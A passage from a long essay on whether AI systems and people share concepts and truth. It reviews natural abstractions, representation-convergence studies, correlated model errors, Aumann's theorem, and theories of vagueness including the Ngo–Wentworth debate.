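
But −5°C would also translate as "cold" and be worth 1, although freezing ruins many vaccines. The method preserves what was in the agent's old model, and that model didn't include why anyone wanted the refrigerator cold. Symmetry causes a different problem. If the two ends of a corridor look and behave alike, a translation that swaps them fits as well as one that doesn't, so an agent whose goal was to reach the left end might go to the right. This is the same problem as Putnam's swap of cats and cherries, with predictions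 in place of sentences. De Blanc offered the method as a starting point, and it is practical only for very small models.

John Wentworth described the human side of the difficulty in 2020 and called it the "pointers problem". People mostly care about things in their model of the world, not about what they observe. A mother wants her son abroad to be happy, which is different from wanting cheerful letters from him. His happiness is a latent variable, something she infers but never observes. To help her, an AI has to find what corresponds to that variable in its own model or in the world.

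Sometimes a person's concept corresponds to nothing in the world. A man may want his ancestors' ghosts to be at peace. If there are no ghosts, information about the world can't identify what he wants, and someone has to decide what would count as respecting his wish. The diamond is an easier case because it exists, but the reporter still needs a pointer to it.

### Natural abstractions

These problems would be much less serious if different minds tended to form the same concepts. Wentworth proposed in 2021 that they do, in what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. It combines three claims. The first is that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away, so a short summary contains everything that does. A litre of gas contains more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, for instance, but someone across the room needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure.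 The second claim is that a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, and the third is that these are the summaries people use in everyday thought.

The most developed mathematics concerns what Wentworth and David Lorell call "natural latents". In the simplest case, with two observations, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, a latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions.

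1. Once we know the variable, *X*<sub>1</sub> tells us nothing more about *X*<sub>2</sub>.
2. We can work out the variable from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone, and also from *X*<sub>2</sub> alone.

In a well-stirred bath with a thermometer at each end, the water temperature approximately meets both conditions. The two readings rise and fall together, but once we know the temperature, the small error in one doesn't help us predict the error in the other. We can also estimate the temperature fairly closely from either reading alone.

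In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell ask when two agents with different internal models can translate between them. Suppose Ann and Bob give the same probabilities to all the observations. Ann explains the observations with a variable *A* that meets the first condition, so *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent given *A*. Bob uses a variable *B* that meets the second, so he can calculate *B* from either *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub> alone. Then *A* determines *B*, because *B* must be independent of itself given *A*, which is possible only if *B* has a single value once *A* is known. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, and Ann and Bob have the same concept in different notation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately, and show that without further assumptions no weaker conditions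 would guarantee a translation.

The theorem shows when concepts must match, but it leaves much of the hypothesis unproved. It assumes that Ann and Bob already make the same predictions, whereas the predictor in the vault is useful because it predicts better than its owner. It also doesn't show that a trained network contains natural latents, or that "diamond" or "fair" is one. A hairline crack in one vaccine vial may leave no trace anywhere else, in which case it fails the second condition and the theorem doesn't cover it. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the research programme in 2023 and criticised it for gaps between its theorems and its claims and for too few experiments. The 2025 theorem fills one of the gaps, but a proof does little to address the shortage of experiments.

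### Comparing the maps inside networks

Machine learning researchers have run many experiments on a related idea. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and captions correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger networks recover more of the reality behind them.

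Researchers compare two networks by checking which items produce similar activations in each. They can't compare the two lists of activations number by number, because the lists differ in length and the third number in one needn't correspond to the third number in the other.

1. They take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with its caption.
2. They run the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and save the activations.
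3. For each picture, they find the ten others with the most similar activations. They do the same for its caption.
4. The alignment score is the share of the ten neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pairs.

If the three pictures nearest a lighthouse in the vision model were numbers 9, 31 and 40, and the three nearest captions in the language model were numbers 9, 31 and 57, the lighthouse would score 2/3 on a three-neighbour version of the measure, because two of the three match.

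Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They also found that language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models. The highest score between language and vision models was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten matched, though chance would give about 0.01. The researchers leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

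"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why different networks might converge on similar representations. Few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The paper also proves that convergence would happen in an idealised world where a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. The network ends up measuring the similarity of two things by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Suppose snow and skis each appear in 10% of scenes and together in 5%. Chance would put them together in 1%, so their similarity is ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. If every scene has exactly one photograph and one caption, these frequencies are the same in both, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on captions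 would learn the same similarities.

Real captions don't match photographs one to one. "A dog on a beach" fits millions of photographs, and no photograph quite conveys a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can agree only as far as their data contain the same information. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a more general theorem. If two media depict one world, and the training pairs in each relate the same states of that world, then the best solutions are the same apart from a rotation. Language models are trained differently, to predict the next token, which may be why they match vision models only partly. The paper reports that a text model with 109 million parameters, trained in the way the theorem describes, aligned with vision better than language models with 70 billion.

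Some of the best evidence for a shared structure came in 2025, when Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the numerical representations that different models give to texts. They had no matched examples, so the method could work only if the two sets of representations had a similar shape. However, they compared text models only with each other, and agreement across media has been harder to establish.

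### What survives stricter tests

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Some measures give unrelated networks a high score when the number of activations recorded per example is large compared with the number of examples. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 chances of a high score by chance, and deeper models give more.

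To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the examples so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, recalculate the best match, and repeat this 200 times. They count only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. The correction reduced the correlation between the language model's ability and one common measure, which compares the overall shape of the two maps, from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' maps are increasingly alike in which items are neighbours, but not in distances or overall shape. They call this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, after Plato's student.

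Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the negative half of that conclusion. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, they argue that correcting the best match over all layers can itself make a trend disappear, so whether the whole map converges remains an open question.

The positive evidence has problems too. When a collection has only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because it contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. With one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pictures to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of models working in the same medium still scored between 0.35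 and 0.62 on large collections, so the size of the collection alone can't explain the drop.

The agreement between pictures and text did persist when Koepke and colleagues scaled the neighbourhood with the collection, using the nearest 1% of items. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. More detailed captions increased the agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Among newer language models, those that did better on reasoning tests were no longer closer to vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) argues in reply that better language models are still closer to vision models if the captions are clean and informative enough. It agrees that models of the same medium remain much more alike than models of different media.

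The result about categories matters for the vault because a shared category is enough to tell a diamond from a stapler, but the owner may need to tell a diamond from a good glass copy. The studies don't compare the AI with its owner. But two vision models agree far better than a vision model and a language model do, so a system that learned from the same kinds of observation as people might share more of their finer distinctions. Encouragingly, Huh and colleagues found that the similarities between colours that models learn from text, and those they learn from images, both resemble the similarities people perceive.

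*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says that researchers don't agree on what models are converging on. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612, and attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared statistics of text. This comparison should be treated with caution because it used a kind of measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated by size. It still shows that models can score high without any knowledge of the world.

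*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the philosophical version of this objection. A similarity between two networks doesn't determine what either one represents. Without an account of what they represent, researchers may mistake a coincidental correlation for a shared picture of reality. The paper suggests studying how a model uses its representations in tasks. This seems right, and it is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, in which a state represents what training selected it to track.

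### Fourteen models and thirty-three kinds of fact

The studies of pictures and captions compare concepts in general. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) focuses on truth, comparing how 14 small language models from six families arrange different kinds of true statements.

He used pairs of sentences, one true and one false, that differ in one detail. The pairs covered 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer and the continent a place is on. For each relation, he found the direction in a model's activations along which the true and false sentences differed most. He then measured the angle between every two directions. The resulting 528 angles show how the kinds of truth are related in that model, and he calculated how well these angles correlated between each pair of models.

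Noise in the maps lowers the correlations between them. If repeated measurements of one model's map correlate at 0.8 with each other and those of another at 0.9, the two models' maps can't be expected to correlate above √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85, even if they are identical. Vicidomini corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by that limit, so 0.68 would become 0.68/0.85 = 0.80. Vicidomini also left out relations on which either model barely separated true from false. Over all 91 pairs of models, the corrected correlation averaged 0.798 and ranged from 0.488 to 0.983. It averaged 0.861 for models in the same family and 0.786 for models in different families.

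Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to explain this. The arrangement was absent from the models' input layer, and in an early layer the average agreement was only about 0.03. Vicidomini also tested whether the models were alike because developers had trained some of them to imitate larger models. Two models that weren't trained this way agreed with the rest at least as well as most of those that were. But he didn't test whether the agreement comes from shared training text, which is the more obvious explanation. The models had at most about three billion parameters, and all the statements came from one dataset, so the result may not hold for larger models or other material.

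The figure of 0.798 measures whether directions that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, such as those for "mother tongue" and "official language". It doesn't mean that the models agree about 80% of facts. Two models could match perfectly on this measure even if only one classified "Peru's official language is Spanish" as true.

### Three kinds of agreement

Two systems can represent things in similar ways, judge the same things to be true, or be right about the facts, and each can happen without the others. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models had similar representations of a problem and still reasoned about it differently. Their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Koepke and colleagues cite studies showing the reverse, in which networks behave alike although their representations don't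 match. Systems can also agree in their judgements and all be wrong, as annotators before 1500 would have been if they had labelled the claim that the sun circles the Earth as true.

A shared ontology makes the second and third kinds of agreement easier to check, because people can tell when two claims conflict, but it doesn't make the claims true.

### Shared data and shared mistakes

Models that learn from the same websites can share the same mistakes. This is the simplest objection to treating convergence as evidence of truth, and it also applied to checkers.

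Different language models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing a mistake.

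When two models make the same errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose each model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²), and an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question, but their shared answer is right only 80% of the time.

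Supporters of convergence can reply that shared data also contains shared facts, and that vision models and language models learn from different material. This is fair, and the difference in material makes a match between a vision model and a language model more interesting than one between two language models. But people chose both what to photograph and what to write about, and often put the photographs and text on the same page. The evidence would be more convincing if systems trained on data from separate instruments still arrived at the same concepts, or agreed about measurements made after their training ended.

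### What Aumann's theorem requires

People sometimes cite Aumann's 1976 theorem as a reason to expect rational agents to agree whatever they have learned. According to the theorem, if two agents start with the same prior probabilities and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge if both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

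The proof starts with the set of possibilities that Ann and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. This set divides completely into separate parts, one for each thing Ann might have learned, and her credence in the claim is *a* in every part. The probability of the claim over the whole set must therefore also be *a*. By the same reasoning, it must equal Bob's credence, *b*. Ann and Bob have the same prior, so this is a single probability and *a* = *b*.

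Both assumptions are strong. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is either a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is in the lower or the upper half, and Bob learns only whether it is a 4. The card is a 1. Ann's credence is 1/2. Bob knows the card isn't a 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, and they still differ. Their credences are not common knowledge, because Bob thinks the card may be a 3, in which case Ann wouldn't know whether he had learned it was a 4, and so wouldn't know his credence. If Bob announces 1/3 and Ann then announces 1/2, Bob can rule out the 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

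Even then, they agree without knowing the fact, since the card is a 1 and both have a credence of 1/2. In a more striking example, Ann sees one coin, Bob sees another, and the question is whether both show the same face. Each has a credence of 1/2, and this is common knowledge from the start, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they had seen.

A better argument for convergence doesn't need a common prior. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that agents who see the same growing body of evidence will come to make nearly the same predictions, provided that neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other thinks possible. Suppose Ann starts at even odds on a claim and Bob at 1,000 to 1 against it, and they see six independent test results, each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann ends at a million to 1 in favour and Bob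 at 1,000 to 1 in favour. Their agreement comes from the evidence, so they will usually end up close to the facts as well as to each other. But they have to see the same evidence and agree on how strongly it supports the claim, and two systems with different ontologies may not agree on that.

### Must ideal reasoners converge?

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues say that much work on alignment depends on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents under ideal conditions would eventually agree on a single ethics through discussion. They doubt this axiom and think alignment doesn't need it. They would treat lasting disagreement as normal and design AI systems to manage it, by adapting a system to its setting and community, revising it continually,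 and spreading authority over it among many bodies.

Centuries of moral argument have left plenty of disagreement, which supports those who doubt convergence. A believer in convergence can reply that nobody has yet argued under ideal conditions, but that makes the axiom very hard to test. A designer who has to choose a system now must do so before the argument is settled.

Their axiom concerns ethics, though, and rejecting convergence on matters of fact requires a further argument. Two communities can disagree indefinitely about whether a vaccine should be compulsory while accepting the same measurement of how many people it protects. That measurement can contradict what either side expected, but it is much less clear what could provide a similar check in a dispute about which values should come first.

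One could also argue that facts don't dictate which concepts to use. A botanist counts a tomato as a fruit and a cook doesn't, and no discovery about tomatoes will make them classify it the same way. But they don't disagree about the tomato itself. Each can learn how the other uses the word "fruit", and the cook can predict what the botanist will call a cucumber. So agents with different ontologies can share a standard of fact, as long as they can translate between those ontologies and check the translation. The cook can check her translation by showing the botanist a cucumber. The owner of the vault has no such test for the cases that matter most, because he can't tell which of the reporter's answers about a hidden theft are right.

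## Vague claims and degrees of truth

A nurse and the clinic's AI model can both report that a refrigerator is at 9°C and use "cold" in the same way, yet there may be no clear answer to whether the refrigerator is cold. "Cold" is vague because no sharp boundary separates cold temperatures from the rest. Many everyday words are like this, so critics of the reality anchor have some reason to doubt that any standard could sort every claim into true and false.

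C. S. Peirce defined vagueness in a 1902 dictionary entry quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He called a proposition vague if it is uncertain whether the speaker would have counted some possible case as covered, and if that uncertainty comes from her unsettled habits of language rather than anyone's ignorance.

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, imagines a word "nice" whose only rules are that a number above 15 is nice and a number below 13 isn't. The word is vague because its meaning doesn't settle whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice. If it had two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", it would be ambiguous instead. A word can be both vague and ambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which has several meanings. Even after someone has chosen one of these meanings, such as emotional harm, there are still borderline cases.

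### The sorites paradox

Vague words produce the sorites paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the Greek philosopher Eubulides probably stated it first, in the 4th century BC. It is named after the Greek word for a heap, since the original version asked how many grains make a heap. A version about height goes as follows.

1. A man who is 2,000 mm tall is tall.
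2. For any height, if a man of that height is tall, so is a man one millimetre shorter.
3. So a man who is 1,000 mm tall is tall.

Applying premise 2 a thousand times leads from 1 to 3. The argument also works in the other direction. If a man of 1,000 mm isn't tall, and one more millimetre never makes a man tall, then nobody is tall.

Rejecting premise 2 also seems to have an odd result. If the man of 2,000 mm is tall and the man of 1,000 mm isn't, then somewhere in the series there must be a tall man and a man one millimetre shorter who isn't tall. But "tall" doesn't seem to have a boundary that sharp.

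Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who helped create modern logic, thought that logic didn't apply to vague words. That avoids the paradox, but logic then wouldn't apply to most of what people and language models say. Most philosophers now look for a fault in the paradox's argument instead.

### Fuzzy logic

One response is that truth comes in degrees. In the 1920s, the logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed logics with more than two truth values. In 1965, the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, which allow any degree of membership from 0 to 1. If a man's degree of membership in the set of tall men is 0.5, then "he is tall" is 0.5 true.

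A fuzzy logic needs rules for compound sentences. Suppose *A* is true to degree *a* and *B* to degree *b*.

| Sentence | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| Not *A* | 1 − *a* |
| *A* and *B*, by Zadeh's minimum rule | min(*a*, *b*) |
| *A* or *B* | max(*a*, *b*) |
| *A* and *B*, by Łukasiewicz's strong conjunction | max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) |
| If *A* then *B*, by Łukasiewicz's rule | min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*) |

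Suppose that "tall" is fully true of men of 1,900 mm or more and fully false of men of 1,700 mm or less, and that its degree of truth falls by 0.005 with each millimetre in between. "Tall" is then 0.5 true of a man of 1,800 mm and 0.495 true of a man of 1,799 mm. "If the first man is tall, so is the second" is true to degree 1 − 0.5 + 0.495 = 0.995. No step in the sorites is less true than that. A general claim is as true as its least true instance, so premise 2 is also 0.995 true.

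This is a good explanation of why the paradox is tempting. Each step looks fine because it is almost completely true, but each can lose 0.005 of the truth, and 200 such losses add up to all of it. Fuzzy logicians disagree about whether the argument is valid. If a valid argument only has to preserve complete truth, the sorites is valid but has a premise that is not quite true. Kenton Machina suggested in 1976 that the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as true as its least true premise. By that definition the sorites is invalid, because its premises are all at least 0.995 true and its conclusion is completely false.

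Fuzzy logic has more trouble with contradictions. The table shows what the two rules for "and" give for the man of 1,800 mm.

| Sentence | Minimum rule | Strong conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| He is tall and he is tall | 0.5 | 0 |
| He is tall and he is not tall | 0.5 | 0 |

If "he is tall" is half true, the minimum rule makes the contradiction "he is tall and he is not tall" half true too. Strong conjunction makes the contradiction completely false, but it does the same to "he is tall and he is tall", which only repeats a half-true sentence. Even if "he is tall" were 0.9 true, joining ten copies of it with strong conjunction would give 0.

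### Fine's blob

Fine thinks no choice of rule will help. He imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" is indefinite, meaning neither true nor false, and so is "The blob is red". "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" means the same as "The blob is pink", so it must be indefinite too. But "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because nothing can be both colours at once.

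Both compound sentences join two indefinite parts with "and", yet one is indefinite and the other is false. So the status of a compound sentence can't depend only on the status of its parts. Fine extends the argument to degrees of truth. If the blob is 0.5 pink and 0.5 red, a rule for "and" would have to turn 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.5 in one sentence and 0 in the other, which no rule can do. Fuzzy logic treats the two colours as unrelated, like "pink" and "small". Fine calls the logical relations that hold even between indefinite sentences "penumbral connections".

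A fuzzy logician could reply that people sometimes accept contradictions about borderline cases. Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, describes an experiment in which David Ripley showed people pictures of a circle and a square at various distances apart and asked how much they agreed with sentences such as "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". There was some evidence that people agreed more in borderline cases, although Lawry calls the results somewhat inconclusive. The people who agreed may have meant that the circle was near in one sense and not in another, which isn't a contradiction.

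Fine's argument refutes rules that calculate a sentence's degree of truth only from the degrees of its parts, but truth might still come in degrees that combine in some other way. Dorothy Edgington has defended degrees that behave like probabilities. The probability that a fair coin lands heads and lands heads is 0.5, and the probability that it lands heads and doesn't land heads is 0, so degrees of this kind give the answers Fine wants for the blob.

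Any theory with degrees of truth still needs a source for its numbers. If a witness says that "the suspect is short" is 0.6 true, it isn't clear what a police officer should infer about the suspect's height. The share of people who would call him short is easy to measure, but it is a fact about those people, like a split among annotators. Some cases are also hard to rank on a single scale. If one patch of colour has a redder hue and another is brighter, neither is clearly "more red".

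### Making a word precise in every acceptable way

Fine's own solution in 1975 was supervaluationism. On this view, a sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither.

Suppose that any cut-off for "tall" from 1,700 to 1,900 mm is acceptable. "He is tall" is then neither true nor false of a man of 1,800 mm, because he meets some cut-offs and not others. But every cut-off puts him on exactly one side, so "He is tall and he is not tall" is false and "He is tall or he is not tall" is true. The same reasoning gives the right results for the blob, provided that every acceptable way of separating pink from red puts it on one side only.

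On this view, premise 2 of the sorites is false because every precise version of "tall" has a cut-off, though the height of the cut-off differs between versions. It is therefore true that one millimetre makes the difference at some height, but not true of any particular height that it does so there. Similarly, "He is tall or he is not tall" is true even when he is a borderline case and neither half is true. Many philosophers find these results hard to accept. The range of acceptable cut-offs also seems vague, since nothing marks 1,700 mm as acceptable and 1,699 mm as unacceptable. This is higher-order vagueness, or vagueness about which cases are borderline.

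In a later paper, Fine replaced supervaluationism with an account in which vagueness concerns how a word applies across a range of cases, not to any single case. Others still defend supervaluationism, which can also produce degrees of truth. If every cut-off has equal weight, about half of them count the man of 1,800 mm as tall, so we could call "He is tall" about 0.5 true. "He is tall and he is not tall" would get 0. These degrees are shares of the total weight, so they obey the laws of probability.

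### Hidden boundaries

Epistemicists think that "tall" has a sharp boundary and that we can't find out where it is. Timothy Williamson is the best-known recent defender of this view. He holds that every man either is tall or isn't, that premise 2 is false, and that ordinary logic needs no changes.

Williamson thinks that the way speakers use a word determines its boundary. We can't discover that boundary because we can't know every detail of their use, or exactly how use determines meaning. He also argues that, because our judgement of heights and of language is inexact, we know that a man is tall only if a man very slightly shorter is also tall. Suppose the boundary is at 1,803 mm, so that men of that height or more are tall. Someone who says that a man of exactly 1,803 mm is tall is right only by luck, because she would say the same of a man of 1,802 mm and be wrong.

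Williamson (1997) notes in *Précis of 'Vagueness'* that this explanation of our ignorance also predicts higher-order vagueness. If knowledge requires a margin for error, so does knowing that we know. We will therefore sometimes be unable to tell whether a case is clear.

Even defenders of epistemicism admit that it is hard to believe. Nobody chose 1,803 mm as the boundary for "tall", and people use the word so differently that it is difficult to see how their usage could set one. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* raises a related objection. Asked whether a two-thirds-full glass is "pretty full", even a person who knew all the relevant facts wouldn't want to say yes or no, so her reluctance can't come from ignorance. An epistemicist would answer that she doesn't know all the relevant facts, since one of them is whether the glass is pretty full. That answer is consistent, but it will persuade only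 someone who already believes in the hidden boundary.

The three theories give different verdicts on the man of 1,800 mm.

| Claim | Fuzzy logic (minimum rule) | Supervaluationism | Epistemicism |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 0.5 true | Neither true nor false | True or false, but nobody can know which |
| He is tall and he is not tall | 0.5 true | False | False |
| He is tall or he is not tall | 0.5 true | True | True |
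| One millimetre makes the difference somewhere | 0.5 true | True, but not of any particular height | True, at a height nobody can know |

All three accept that he is 1,800 mm tall and that a man of 1,900 mm is taller. They can therefore disagree about whether he is "tall" while agreeing completely about the measurement.

### Is it true that the Earth is a sphere?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, brought a version of this dispute into discussions of AI in 2024. He criticized Bayesianism, the view that an ideal reasoner gives each proposition a credence and revises it by the laws of probability as evidence arrives. Bayesians usually assume that every proposition is either true or false, and Ngo rejects that assumption.

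Ngo's reasons go beyond vagueness. "There is a shop 500 metres from my house" may be roughly true but not exactly true. Other claims are true in one context and false in another. If the only water in a refrigerator is in the cells of an eggplant, "there is water in the refrigerator" may be such a claim. False claims also differ from nonsense. The false claim "There is a tiger in my house" becomes true when negated, but "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is still nonsense. Ngo admits that a single scale from 0 to 1 may be too simple to capture all these differences.

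His main proposal is to reason with models of the world instead of single propositions. He uses "model" to mean a structure that describes some part of reality, such as a set of equations for the weather or a sphere that stands for the Earth. Someone's model of a friend's character or of how liquids flow contains far more than that person could put into sentences. A neural network may also contain a great deal of knowledge, even though a weight of 0.3 doesn't mean that anything in the world has the value 0.3.

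He uses the shape of the Earth to show why the choice matters.

1. The Earth is a sphere.
2. Every point on the surface of a sphere is equally far from its centre.
3. So every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre.

The first statement seems mostly true and the second exactly true, but the third seems false because it implies that there are no mountains. Ngo's solution is to apply the geometry only within the model. The claim that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre is true in the spherical model of the Earth. We can then ask separately how well the whole model fits the Earth. It fits much better than a flat model, and it is useful for astronomy but not for deciding where to ski.

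### Measuring the error in metres

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, replied that degrees of truth are the wrong way to handle vague claims. If the shop is 520 metres away, the claim that it is 500 metres away is wrong by 20 metres, and calling the claim "0.96 true" would only hide the size of the error. An error of 20 metres may not matter to someone walking to the shop, but it might to someone laying a cable.

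The same treatment works for the Earth. Every point on its surface, land or sea, is within about 15 km of a sphere with a radius of 6,371 km, an error of less than 0.25%. That statement is plainly true, and it is more useful than "'The Earth is a sphere' is 0.9 true", because a reader can tell whether 15 km matters for what she is doing.

Wentworth replies that a Bayesian can treat vague words as a source of uncertainty about what the speaker means. The Bayesian's model of the world can include a latent variable for that meaning, with the words, the situation and the speaker's later explanations as evidence about it.

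Lawry reports similar proposals from Dennis Lindley and Peter Cheeseman, who both argued that probability can handle vague claims. Cheeseman treated vagueness as uncertainty about the definition of a word. On this view, the witness's 0.6 can combine her uncertainty about the suspect's height with her uncertainty about what counts as "short". Suppose she thinks he was equally likely to be 165 cm or 175 cm tall. She is 90% sure that the police would count 165 cm as short, and 30% sure that they would count 175 cm as short. Her credence that he is short is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

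Ngo objected that there may be nothing to be uncertain about. If a friend predicts that humanity will be "extinct" in a century and has never considered whether our genetically engineered descendants would count as human, there may be no fact about whether she meant to include them. Wentworth answered that a reasoner who knows every physical fact can still be uncertain about a latent variable.

His example was the temperature of a gas. In a standard statistical model, the temperature determines how widely the molecules' speeds vary. Someone who estimates it from the velocities of 100 molecules will be uncertain by about 8%, even if those molecules are the whole gas and she knows every velocity exactly. With 10<sup>22</sup> molecules the uncertainty is less than one part in 100 billion, but it never reaches zero. The temperature in this model is still useful for making predictions, even though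 it doesn't stand for any further fact that she could look up.

This shows that the mathematics permits permanent uncertainty, but it is less clear that this uncertainty is a credence in the usual sense. On Bruno de Finetti's account, having a credence of 0.6 in a claim means being willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true. If nothing could ever settle whether the friend's prediction covers engineered humans, nobody could pay out on the bet. A Bayesian can bet instead on what the friend will say when asked, and a variable for her meaning might help predict that. But this would be a prediction about her answer, not about whether her original claim was true.

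### Does "sphere" change its meaning?

About a year later, Ngo said that the exchange hadn't changed his mind much. He argued that uncertainty and vagueness are different because only uncertainty obeys the laws of probability, and he again used the sphere as his example. A Bayesian must give a claim at least as much credence as any claim that implies it. So if Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence between 0.8 and 0.9 to allow for its vagueness, and is certain of the geometry, he must give at least 0.8 to the clearly false claim that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the centre.

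The argument works only if its words keep the same meaning throughout. "Sphere" can mean a perfect sphere or something round to within, say, 1%, and "equally far" can also be exact or approximate.

| How to read the words | The Earth is a sphere | Points on a sphere are equally far from its centre | Points on the Earth are equally far from its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both exactly | False | True | False |
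| Both to within 1% | True | True | True |
| "Sphere" to within 1%, "equally far" exactly | True | False | False |

No row has two true premises and a false conclusion. The example seems to have them because we read "sphere" loosely in the first sentence and exactly in the second. A Bayesian who is 85% sure that the speaker means the loose sense can assign 0.85 to both the first sentence and the conclusion, as long as she reads both loosely. The conclusion may sound false because describing every point as equally far from the centre invites an exact reading. Ngo made nearly the same observation in 2024, when he wrote that rewording a claim in a logically equivalent way can change its implied context. The sphere example therefore doesn't show that vagueness breaks the laws of probability.

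Fuzzy logic has no advantage over the Bayesian approach here. By Łukasiewicz's rule, "if the Earth is a sphere, its points are equally far from the centre" is completely true only if the second part is at least as true as the first. Someone who calls the first part 0.85 true and the conditional completely true must therefore call the second part at least 0.85 true. Similarly, a Bayesian who gives the first part a probability of 0.85 and is certain of the conditional must give the second part a probability of at least 0.85.

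Borderline contradictions would be a better example for Ngo, because probability gives every contradiction 0. If people who understood the question, and weren't changing the sense of a word midway, still rated "he is tall and he is not tall" as half true, their use of "true" would violate the laws of probability. Ripley's results are weak evidence that people do this. Lawry shows how both sides could be right by allowing "borderline" as a third status and defining a sentence's degree of truth as the average of the probability that it is clearly true and the probability that it is not clearly false. If a man is certainly borderline tall, "he is tall" gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. If the convention for "and" also allows contradictions to be borderline, "he is tall and he is not tall" gets 0.5 as well. Lawry's degrees follow the minimum and maximum rules when the only uncertainty is about how vague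 the language is.

Ngo also suggested another way to distinguish uncertainty from vagueness. Uncertainty remains after a reasoner has fixed her language, while vagueness arises when she could still choose between several languages. This fits the sphere example well, since the puzzle disappears once someone chooses how precise "sphere" should be. Ngo hasn't yet turned the idea into a formal theory.

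### Can a whole model be nearly true?

In the same reflection, Ngo conceded that most formal accounts of fuzzy truth "seem pretty useless" and regretted having started with them. He mainly wanted to defend the claim that reasoning should use models, and that models can be more or less true even if nobody knows how to define this precisely.

Scientific theories are his best case. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it is presumably not completely true, but it would be absurd to simply call it false. Newton's theory is further from the truth, and Aristotle's is much further. A Bayesian who is sure that none of them is exactly right has to give all three a credence close to 0, even though some are much closer to the truth than others.

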